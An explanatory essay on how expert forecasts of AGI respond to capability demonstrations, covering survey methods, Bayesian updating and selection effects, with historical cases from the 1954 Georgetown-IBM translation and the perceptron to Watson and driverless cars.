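# How expert opinion on AI progress shifts after capability demonstrations, and the risk of overreacting

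## What a capability demonstration is, and what would count as overreacting to one

A capability demonstration is a public result meant to show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something. It may be a match against a champion, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a staged demo, a mathematical proof or a product that anyone can try. The practice is about as old as the field. In 1954 a computer translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

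Results like these lead many researchers and forecasters to bring forward the date by which they expect AI to match or beat people at most cognitive work, which most writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some also raise or lower their estimate of how dangerous advanced AI is. Such revisions have been wrong in both directions. Experts have hailed some systems that later disappointed, and many forecasts made between 2022 and 2026 underestimated the speed of progress.

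An *update* is a change in a stated probability or date after new evidence. It is an overreaction if it is larger than the evidence warrants given what the person believed before, and an underreaction if it is smaller. The same result can justify a large update for an expert who didn't expect it and little or no update for one who did.

### What a forecast of AGI contains

Most of the forecasts at issue are *timelines*, which AI forecasters use to mean probability distributions over the date when a given level of AI arrives. People usually report only the median, the year by which they think that AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone with a median of 2045 might also think there is a 10% chance it arrives by 2030. A demonstration could raise that 10% to 20% and barely shift the median, so anyone who follows only medians can miss a large update about the near term.

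In a forecast, the level of AI specified matters as much as the year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, separates the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Even small changes of wording can produce very different forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. The two events sound nearly identical, and Grace,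 Stewart and colleagues could not say why the answers were 69 years apart.

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten events given a 10% chance occurs. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The instructions to the AI models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) therefore pair calibration with *resolution*, which means giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. Measuring either requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. No such set of forecasts exists for AGI, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and good calibration on short, well-specified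 questions may not carry over to it.

### Where the forecasts come from

The best-known numbers come from surveys of researchers. For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of the 18,459 with working addresses replied (15%). Each respondent who got a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average crossed 50%. The weakness of surveys is that the results depend on how the questions are phrased. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. On the every-task question, the first group's combined 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's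 was 34 years away.

The analyst's choices add to this. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same answers and arrived at 2073. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median of the curves instead of their mean. He has little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much surer that the headline result should include the spread of responses. The middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048.

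Fixed panels question the same people repeatedly. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP has trouble with questions that can't be settled cleanly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a wave in which panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected that agreement. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a date of 2050. These answers combine a view about AI with a guess about what other panelists will accept. After critics complained that an earlier report had presented guesses of this kind as plain probabilities, the institute reworded both the report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*.

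Forecasting sites such as Metaculus combine probabilities that anyone can enter, and the combined figure can change within hours of a new model's release. Their questions have to be narrow, though, because someone must be able to check the answer. A checkable test for "AGI" tends to set a lower bar than most experts have in mind, which makes the forecast dates earlier. Betting markets have the added advantage that traders lose money when they are wrong. But a bet on a distant date ties up the stake for years, so few people trade, and one rich trader with an interest in the AI business can push the price.

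The rest of the record consists of public statements: interviews, essays, company documents and blog posts. Some are careful, such as the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, publish revised medians for named individuals and define what is being forecast. Most are looser, and their speakers choose when to make them and how to word them. People who have just changed their minds have more to announce than people who have not. Some speakers also have money at stake, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most heavily often make the boldest claims about dates.

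An average can also move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose half the respondents to a survey say 2060 and half say 2040, for a mean of 2050. If the next round draws 20% of its answers from the first group and 80% from the second, the mean falls to 2044. This was a concern with ESPAI, whose every-task median moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023 while the survey expanded from two conferences to six venues. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two and found their opinions very similar to everyone else's, so the new venues probably don't explain the shift. This check can't rule out that a different sort of person chose to answer, though the team looked for signs of such a bias and found none large enough to matter.

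Surveying the same people again is a more direct solution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that combined a new sample of conference authors with a panel of people who had answered before. LEAP can do this routinely. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) twice rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these modest increases reflect changes of mind.

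### How far one result should move a forecast

Probability theory has a rule for the size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to AGI arriving by a certain date, and a laboratory announces that its system will attempt a hard task in public. The forecaster thinks the attempt has a 60% chance of success if AGI will arrive by that date and a 30% chance if it won't, since a system might manage this one task and still be far from general ability. Success therefore has a Bayes factor of 60/30, or 2. It would double the forecaster's odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%.

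Failure is also evidence. Its probability is 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.7 if it is not, so the Bayes factor is about 0.57, and the forecaster's probability that AGI is near falls from 10% to about 6%.

The overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.33. So the forecaster expects to end at 18% with probability 0.33 and at 6% with probability 0.67, and the weighted average is 10%, the same as the starting probability. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) named the general rule that today's probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities one might hold after seeing the evidence. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation.

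A common way to break this rule is to update on only one of the two outcomes. Suppose the forecaster would go to 18% after a success but stay at 10% after a failure, dismissing it as an engineering delay. The probability-weighted average of those two forecasts is 12.7%, which contradicts the 10% stated today. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with a seventeenth-century priest's account of witch trials, in which fear and calm were both taken as proof of guilt. Somebody who reads every success as a sign of AGI and no failure as a sign against it makes the same mistake, as does a sceptic who does the reverse. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance what they would conclude from either outcome.

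The rule allows people to predict the direction of an update in some cases, though it is sometimes taken to forbid this. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, illustrates the point with an example credited to Katja Grace. Passengers on a river boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. They will soon pass the place where a sign would stand if there were no waterfall. Most likely they will see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. They can consistently expect this rise because it is small and is balanced by the smaller chance of seeing a sign, which would take the risk to zero.

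A person should never give more than a 1-in-*x* chance to an *x*-fold increase in one of their own probabilities, since otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would exceed their present one. Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, along with a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the danger at about 8% on meeting such systems, but on reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that. A reaction like this to a new model can look like an overreaction when the earlier estimate was too low, though the fear may also be excessive. Carlsmith grants that someone with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they will panic on board, and he treats whether to trust the view from a distance or the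 view up close as a matter of judgment.

This arithmetic does not show that 0.6 and 0.3 were sensible figures. An expert who believes a narrow trick can solve the task might put the chance of success at 0.5 either way, and would then be right not to change their view. When two experts disagree about whether a reaction was excessive, they usually disagree about those two likelihoods, often without having stated them.

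### When companies choose what to show

The worked example assumed that the laboratory named the task and date beforehand and that everyone would see a failure, which is seldom true of real demonstrations. A company can try many things in private and publish only the successes, so a striking success becomes likely even if AGI is far away. Suppose this raises the probability of a striking success in that case from 0.3 to 0.55. The Bayes factor falls to 0.6/0.55, or about 1.09, and the success moves the forecaster from 10% to about 11% instead of 18%.

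Holding the 0.6 fixed is a simplification, since private attempts would make a success more likely whether or not AGI is near. When the company makes three independent attempts and shows the public only a success, the chance of at least one success is 0.94 if AGI is near and 0.66 if it is not.

| How the result reaches the public | Chance of a visible success if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Bayes factor of a success | Forecast after a success | Forecast after none |
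|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, announced in advance | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 18% | 6% |
| Successes only, simple version | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 11% | 9% |
| Best of three private attempts | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 14% | 2% |

The bottom row implies that if a company tried several times and would surely have publicized any success, its silence is stronger evidence than a single public failure would have been. In practice, outsiders rarely know how many attempts the company made, or whether it made any.

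The way developers run and report tests is another source of selection. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that developers often report benchmark scores obtained with nonstandard prompts, and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores. They also describe how Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick specially tuned for conversational style on a public leaderboard, although the model it released was quite different. A reader who knows about these practices should discount the score but not ignore it, because a Bayes factor of 1.09 or 1.4 is still above 1.

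People tend to overreact to weak evidence of this kind. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a single clue about which of two equally likely states was true, and varied the clue's reliability across 16 levels. People changed their beliefs too much when the clue was right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were, and too little when it was right at least two-thirds of the time. They judged the evidence about right at 64% reliability, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.8. By that measure, the trial announced in advance, with a factor of 2, is close to the point where people judge evidence correctly, while the selected success, at 1.09, is well within the range where they overreact. The participants were not AI experts and the task was abstract,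 but the economists found the same pattern in sports betting and stock-index options, where real money was at stake.

The same work finds that people also give too little weight to the number of signals, which can lead sceptics to update too little. Five independent results, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5, have a combined factor of about 7.6 and would raise a forecast from 10% to 46%, but a person who weighed each one separately could dismiss them all. This calculation only holds if the results are independent, and five high scores from one model on similar tests are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

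### Is it real, what does it imply, and what should anyone do?

Arguments about a demonstration often confuse three questions. The first is whether the result is real, which means checking that the system did what its makers reported, under the stated conditions and without having seen the answers. Sarma and colleagues mention a test in which researchers deleted answer options from a well-known exam-style benchmark, and GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, correctly guessed the missing options 57% of the time. This suggests that exam material had leaked into its training data.

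The Bayes factor measures how strongly a genuine result supports claims about other abilities or about timelines, which is a separate question from whether the result is genuine. AI systems have uneven abilities. A model may write code at an expert's level and fail at elementary physical reasoning, so excellence at one task is weaker evidence of other abilities than it would be in a person. Most of these arguments are mainly about how much weaker it is, and checking the original result won't settle that.

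The right response to a demonstration depends on values and the consequences of acting, as well as on probabilities. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reasonably act differently, and a small chance of a very large harm may justify precautions. Someone who raises a probability estimate from 10% to 11% and then calls for new safeguards has not overreacted in their beliefs, even if the safeguards are unwarranted. Whether a demonstration is genuine is also a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Developers can prove that their result is genuine without showing that AGI is close, and the result may still be genuine if critics show that a predicted date was too early.

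### What a failed forecast can and cannot prove

A single outcome can't show whether an update was too large or too small. The forecaster who went from 10% to 18% after a success still gave an 82% chance that the date would pass without AGI. If it does, that won't show that 18% was too high, just as AGI arriving on time wouldn't show that it was too low.

A more confident forecast that fails counts more heavily against the forecaster, but it still doesn't show that the update was the mistake. Someone who started at 60% and applied the same Bayes factor of 2 would have gone to 75%. If the predicted development doesn't arrive, the most likely error may be the initial 60%, which didn't depend on the demonstration. A forecaster can also overreact badly to a weak demonstration and still turn out to be right because of later, unrelated breakthroughs.

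A reversal also doesn't prove that the first move was wrong. A forecaster who goes up on one result and comes back down on the next may have read both correctly, and under conservation of expected evidence some movement in each direction is normal. A long run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, although the river example shows that a little predictable drift can occur without error. Telling overreaction from bad luck requires either likelihoods that the forecaster wrote down before the result or a large number of forecasts. Economists have used the second approach to build statistical tests for excess movement in beliefs. These tests work only on averages, because even a perfect reasoner's single update can look too large or too small.

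## Machine translation in 1954 and the perceptron in 1958

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed English translations within seconds. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." IBM had built the program with Georgetown University, and the demonstration made front pages across the United States. In the New York Times article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store or languages it could translate.

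### Six rules and 250 words

The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Its dictionary gave each item one or two English equivalents and numerical codes that the rules used to choose between equivalents or change the word order. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", so the program checked the ending and printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*. Another rule swapped the words in *gyeneral mayor* to give "major general".

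The project's leader, Leon Dostert, had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration, as the historian Hutchins recounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004). Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin chose just over 60 sentences for it. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns: "They prepare TNT", "TNT is prepared out of coal", "Starch is produced out of potatoes". The rest covered subjects such as law and military affairs, and journalists preferred to quote these.

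The selected sentences avoided most of what makes translation hard. They included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The rules used only neighbouring items. Hutchins thinks the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns with a larger dictionary. However, the team had written the entries and codes for the general sentences specifically for the demonstration, and he sees no way to extend that method.

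Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages. Hutchins found in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that newspapers copied this forecast word for word from IBM's press release. Nearly all also reported Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

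Other researchers in the field were dismissive. They disliked research conducted through newspapers and suspected that the computer had stored whole sentences. Those who changed their minds were mostly outsiders, including funders. In 1956 Georgetown received a large grant, officially from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the Central Intelligence Agency. Soviet researchers had by then built a similar prototype, which seems to have helped secure the grant. The new Georgetown team studied the 1954 program's code for a few months and then abandoned it.

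### Bar-Hillel's objection and the ALPAC report

The best-known argument against machine translation came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired in 1951 to survey the field's prospects. In 1960 he asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, but no rule about grammar or neighbouring words supplies that fact. A program would need general knowledge of the world, and Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a machine an encyclopedia's worth of it was fanciful. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible and recommended that machines and human editors share the work.

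In 1964 the government agencies funding the research had an expert committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), set up to review it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machine output with human translation on quality, speed and cost. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21% more slowly and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. Human editing narrowed the gap but used up the savings. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, which was less than its own translators cost ($40) but more than outside contractors charged ($33).

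ALPAC also printed recent output from four systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the old sentences were easier to read. One of the newer systems, essentially Georgetown's, had turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls the comparison a major flaw because the later systems were translating unprepared scientific text and two of them were still experimental. He is right that it doesn't show a decline over ten years of research, but it does show how little the 1954 output had revealed about performance on text the builders had not chosen.

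The committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and no shortage of human translators. It did not call the goal impossible, and it quoted Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation work and was convinced that fully automatic translation would someday become feasible and economical, though the date was "anybody's guess". The committee also wanted the government to keep funding the study of language by computer as a science.

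Many readers of the ALPAC report took away the simpler message that machine translation was hopeless. Substantial American funding ended for about twenty years, although Hutchins shows that the report was not the only cause. Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963, and three other university projects had ended before the report appeared. Groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. Hutchins also estimates that the government had spent $12–13 million on the research, not the $20 million that ALPAC gave for translation and related subjects.

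### What the perceptron learned

The decade's second famous demonstration involved a machine that learned from examples instead of following a linguist's rules. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research presented the *perceptron* to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt had not yet built it, so he simulated it on an IBM computer. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that the simulated machine was shown 100 squares, each on the left or right of its field of view, and identified the correct side 97 times. Rosenblatt said it had learned the distinction after 30 to 40 squares.

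A perceptron has a grid of light sensors, a layer of "association units" that are each wired to a few sensors, and a response unit. The response unit multiplies each incoming signal *v* by an adjustable weight *w* and fires if the total reaches a threshold θ:

output = 1 if *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ ≥ θ, and otherwise 0

After a wrong answer, a training rule adjusts the perceptron's weights. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that this procedure finds suitable weights in a finite number of steps if such weights exist.

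The machine grouped images by how much they overlapped on the grid and had not learned what a square is. It detected nothing in common between a square on the left and a square on the right. If Rosenblatt had shown it triangles and squares of similar size in random positions, it could not have told them apart. The New York Times nevertheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the Times, Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that translating speech instantly was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

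Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and in his 1962 book he set out the perceptron's limits at length. But Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that a government body needs press releases to keep public support. Researchers also responded to the publicity, and perhaps as many as a hundred groups experimented with perceptrons in the following years.

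### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who favoured programming computers with explicit symbols and rules, proved that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain tasks in any practical way. One is *parity*, deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even. The smallest case has two inputs, and the unit should fire if exactly one is on. It must fire on either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be at least θ. It must not fire when both are off, so θ must be greater than zero. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both are on. On a larger grid, a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is wired to every point, which defeats the purpose of combining many small local observations.

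Their argument about connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, is similar and applies when each association unit covers only a small patch. A figure in two pieces might be joined by a change at its left end or by a different change at its right end, but remain in two pieces if both changes are made. Each change alone must raise the total above the threshold. Together they raise it further, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

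These proofs do not cover networks with more than one adjustable layer. Adding a single intermediate unit solves the two-input problem. The unit fires only when both inputs are on and then cancels their effect on the output. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good method for training such networks. Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find one, but they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called the question an important research problem and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem.

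David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that perceptron researchers had always seen the single-layer machine as just a temporary step. He added that people can't judge parity or connectedness at a glance either. The second point is weaker, since an ordinary computer program can easily do both.

The field's collapse began before Minsky and Papert's book came out. By 1966 a leading group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to robotics, and another, at Stanford University, was turning to signal processing. A Navy official told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book was published. But Minsky and Papert had been making their case in public for years, and Papert later acknowledged that part of their motive was to stop funds going to such work. Their theorems were sound, but people overreacted by treating a proof about one layer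 as if it applied to all neural networks, which is as large a leap as the one from 100 squares to a conscious machine.

### The "first step" objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the mid-1960s onwards, saw such episodes as examples of the "first step fallacy", a name he credits to Bar-Hillel in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Calling an early success a "first step" assumes that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal, but there may be an obstacle that does not appear in the small case. A person who climbs a hill has gained height but is not on the way to the sky. The same objection applies to narrow successes of the 2010s, such as Watson, driverless cars and radiology software.

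The Georgetown program fits this description closely. The obstacle Bar-Hillel named was knowledge of the world, and the team had chosen sentences that did not require it. Because the team had fitted the dictionary to the sentences, the output would have been good whether general translation was five years away or fifty, so its Bayes factor for Dostert's forecast was close to 1. The program still had slight value as evidence. Work on machine translation had been almost entirely theoretical until then, and the program showed that a 1954 computer could handle words at all.

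The perceptron is harder to judge. Enlarging the 1958 machine would not have produced one that recognized faces, and Rosenblatt warned that complex scenes would require an excessive number of association units. But later networks kept his central idea of adjusting weights in response to errors. In the 1980s researchers popularized back-propagation, a method of working out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error, which solved the training problem that had stopped the field in the 1960s. The perceptron was a first step, but nobody could have known this from the 1958 demonstration, in which it sorted squares.

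Defenders of the early optimists can go further and argue that both research lines succeeded. Machines now recognize faces and translate speech, as newspapers predicted in 1958. Since the mid-2010s the leading translation programs have been many-layered neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, so Rosenblatt's approach eventually solved Dostert's problem. These systems usually translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly, although nobody wrote an encyclopedia for them. On this view the optimists correctly predicted what machines would be able to do, and were wrong only about when and, in Dostert's case, by what method.

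That is a good answer to anyone who said machines would never do these things. Dreyfus sometimes came close to saying so. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for table tennis, and robots have since beaten amateur players. But eventual success is a poor defence of the forecasts themselves. Dostert had said three to five years, sponsors paid for research in that expectation, and good general translation took about sixty years. Of the people quoted here, Yngve showed the best judgment. He expected success, identified the kind of knowledge that was missing and declined to give a date.

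### Ninety-five predictions

Two cases are too few to show whether such errors were typical. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) assembled a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They argued on theoretical grounds that such forecasts should be poor, and compared the predictions with one another, with those of non-experts and with earlier failed predictions. The experts disagreed considerably with each other. The most common prediction among both experts and non-experts was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

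Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which became one of the paper's best-known results. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and noted that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction means this dataset is not evidence that experts predict no better than non-experts, but it doesn't show that they predict better.

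The cluster at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that comparison. Forecasters may favor this range, as is commonly suggested, because it is close enough to make the work seem urgent and far enough away that nobody will soon check, but the cluster alone doesn't prove this. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each coming year has a median forecast of 20 years, and can consistently repeat that forecast every year until AI arrives. They should still become less confident in the 3.4% as the years pass without success.

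Another weakness of the sample is that people who publish a date have chosen to do so. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most did not expect human-level AI within about forty years. The known public predictions made before 1980 all proved too early. Michie's survey covered roughly ten times as many people as those predictions did, but the database appears to count it as a single prediction.

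## Watson, driverless cars and radiology in the 2010s

In January 2011 an IBM computer called Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The show's writers supplied the clues, which were new to Watson, whereas the team behind the 1954 translation program had picked the sentences for its own test. Watson's ability was genuine, as were the abilities of the cars that drove themselves around a mock town in 2007 and the neural networks that learned to recognize photographs from 2012 onwards. Experts and companies concluded that roads and hospitals would soon change, and many of them gave dates that proved far too early.

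### How Watson answered questions

On *Jeopardy!* the fastest player to press the buzzer gets to answer, and a wrong answer costs money, so a good player must know when to stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) described IBM's method a few months before the match. Watson first identified what kind of thing the clue asked for, such as a city or a chess move. It then searched a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other text for candidate answers, often finding hundreds. Many separate programs scored each candidate on such things as whether it was the right kind of thing, whether the dates fitted, and how closely a passage about it matched the wording of the clue. A formula that IBM had tuned on thousands of old clues turned these scores into an estimated chance that the candidate was correct. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its highest estimate was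 high enough.

Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. It also made a mistake that no strong human player would make, answering "Toronto" to a clue about Chicago's airports in the category "U.S. Cities". Its confidence estimate for that answer was low, and it lost only the $947 it had bet.

The day after the victory, IBM announced in an advertisement that it was already exploring how to apply Watson to "the rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia". Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, reports that the project's lead scientist, whose team had spent almost four years on a single game, was urging caution inside the company.

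### Watson in the cancer clinics

A quiz clue has one correct answer, usually already written down somewhere, so IBM could count Watson's mistakes immediately. In cancer care, specialists often disagree about the best treatment for a patient, much of the relevant information is in doctors' abbreviated notes, and it can take years to learn whether a choice was right.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston reportedly spent $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for its oncologists (cited in BigDATAwire, 2021). It shelved the project in 2016 without putting the adviser into routine use. The hospital had meanwhile changed its electronic records system, and the adviser did not work with the new one.

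IBM built a second product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Mark Kris, who led the work there, said that the information a doctor takes from a study "may not be the major point of the study". Watson could find statistical associations in medical papers but did not read them as an oncologist would. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the product's recommendations all came from human trainers, who laboriously entered how doctors should treat each kind of patient. IBM replied that the product was in its infancy, was improving rapidly and saved doctors time.

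The product therefore spread one hospital's preferences. Doctors at an Indian hospital found that its recommendations matched their panel's in 93% of breast cancer cases, while a South Korean hospital found 49% agreement for colon cancer. Neither figure measures whether the advice helped patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents in which specialists had identified unsafe recommendations, apparently for invented test patients. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for just over $1 billion.

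Watson's quiz win was good evidence that a computer could find facts in text quickly and estimate how likely its answers were to be right. It was only weak evidence that Watson would soon advise oncologists, with a Bayes factor not much above 1, because a team with four years and thousands of clues with known answers could probably have built a quiz champion whether or not the same method would work in a clinic.

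### Driverless cars

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and a Stanford University team won. In 2007, six vehicles finished a course of about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, obeying traffic rules alongside other driverless vehicles and human drivers. Google hired several of the contests' leading engineers and started its own driverless car project in 2009.

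After such rapid progress, short forecasts seemed reasonable.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast or goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | Ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years | The first driverless service open to the public started in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Almost all teenagers who wanted to travel by car alone still needed one |
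| 2015 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | In 2018 Tesla's drivers still had to watch the road |
| 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels, for ride-hailing, in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company in 2022 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft co-founder | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |

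All of these forecasters had products to promote. Some experts were more careful. Urmson himself said in 2016 that the technology might take three to thirty years to reach people, depending on the place and conditions. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in early 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere.

Most forecasters underestimated the difference between driving well and almost never making a serious mistake. Suppose one car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles on average and another every million miles. The first is useless as a taxi, but its chance of completing a 60-mile course without such an error is e^(−60/1,000), or about 94%, compared with over 99.9% for the second. A clean run therefore has a Bayes factor of only about 1.06 in favour of the safer car, so nobody could have told the two apart by watching the 2007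 race.

Proving that a car is safe takes far more driving. When researchers at RAND worked through the problem in 2016, Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that its fatality rate is below the human rate *r* once e^(−*rn*) falls to 0.05. This requires *n* to be about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, passed 300 million autonomous miles only in October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Developers can learn from minor crashes much sooner, but those don't show how often the worst ones will happen.

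Unusual situations caused the best-known failures. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024.

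Regulation explains less of the delay. Arizona had welcomed test cars with few conditions since 2015, yet five years passed before the public there could hail a driverless car. Rules have mattered more since the technology began to work. Waymo needed state approval in August 2026 before it could carry paying passengers across much more of California.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

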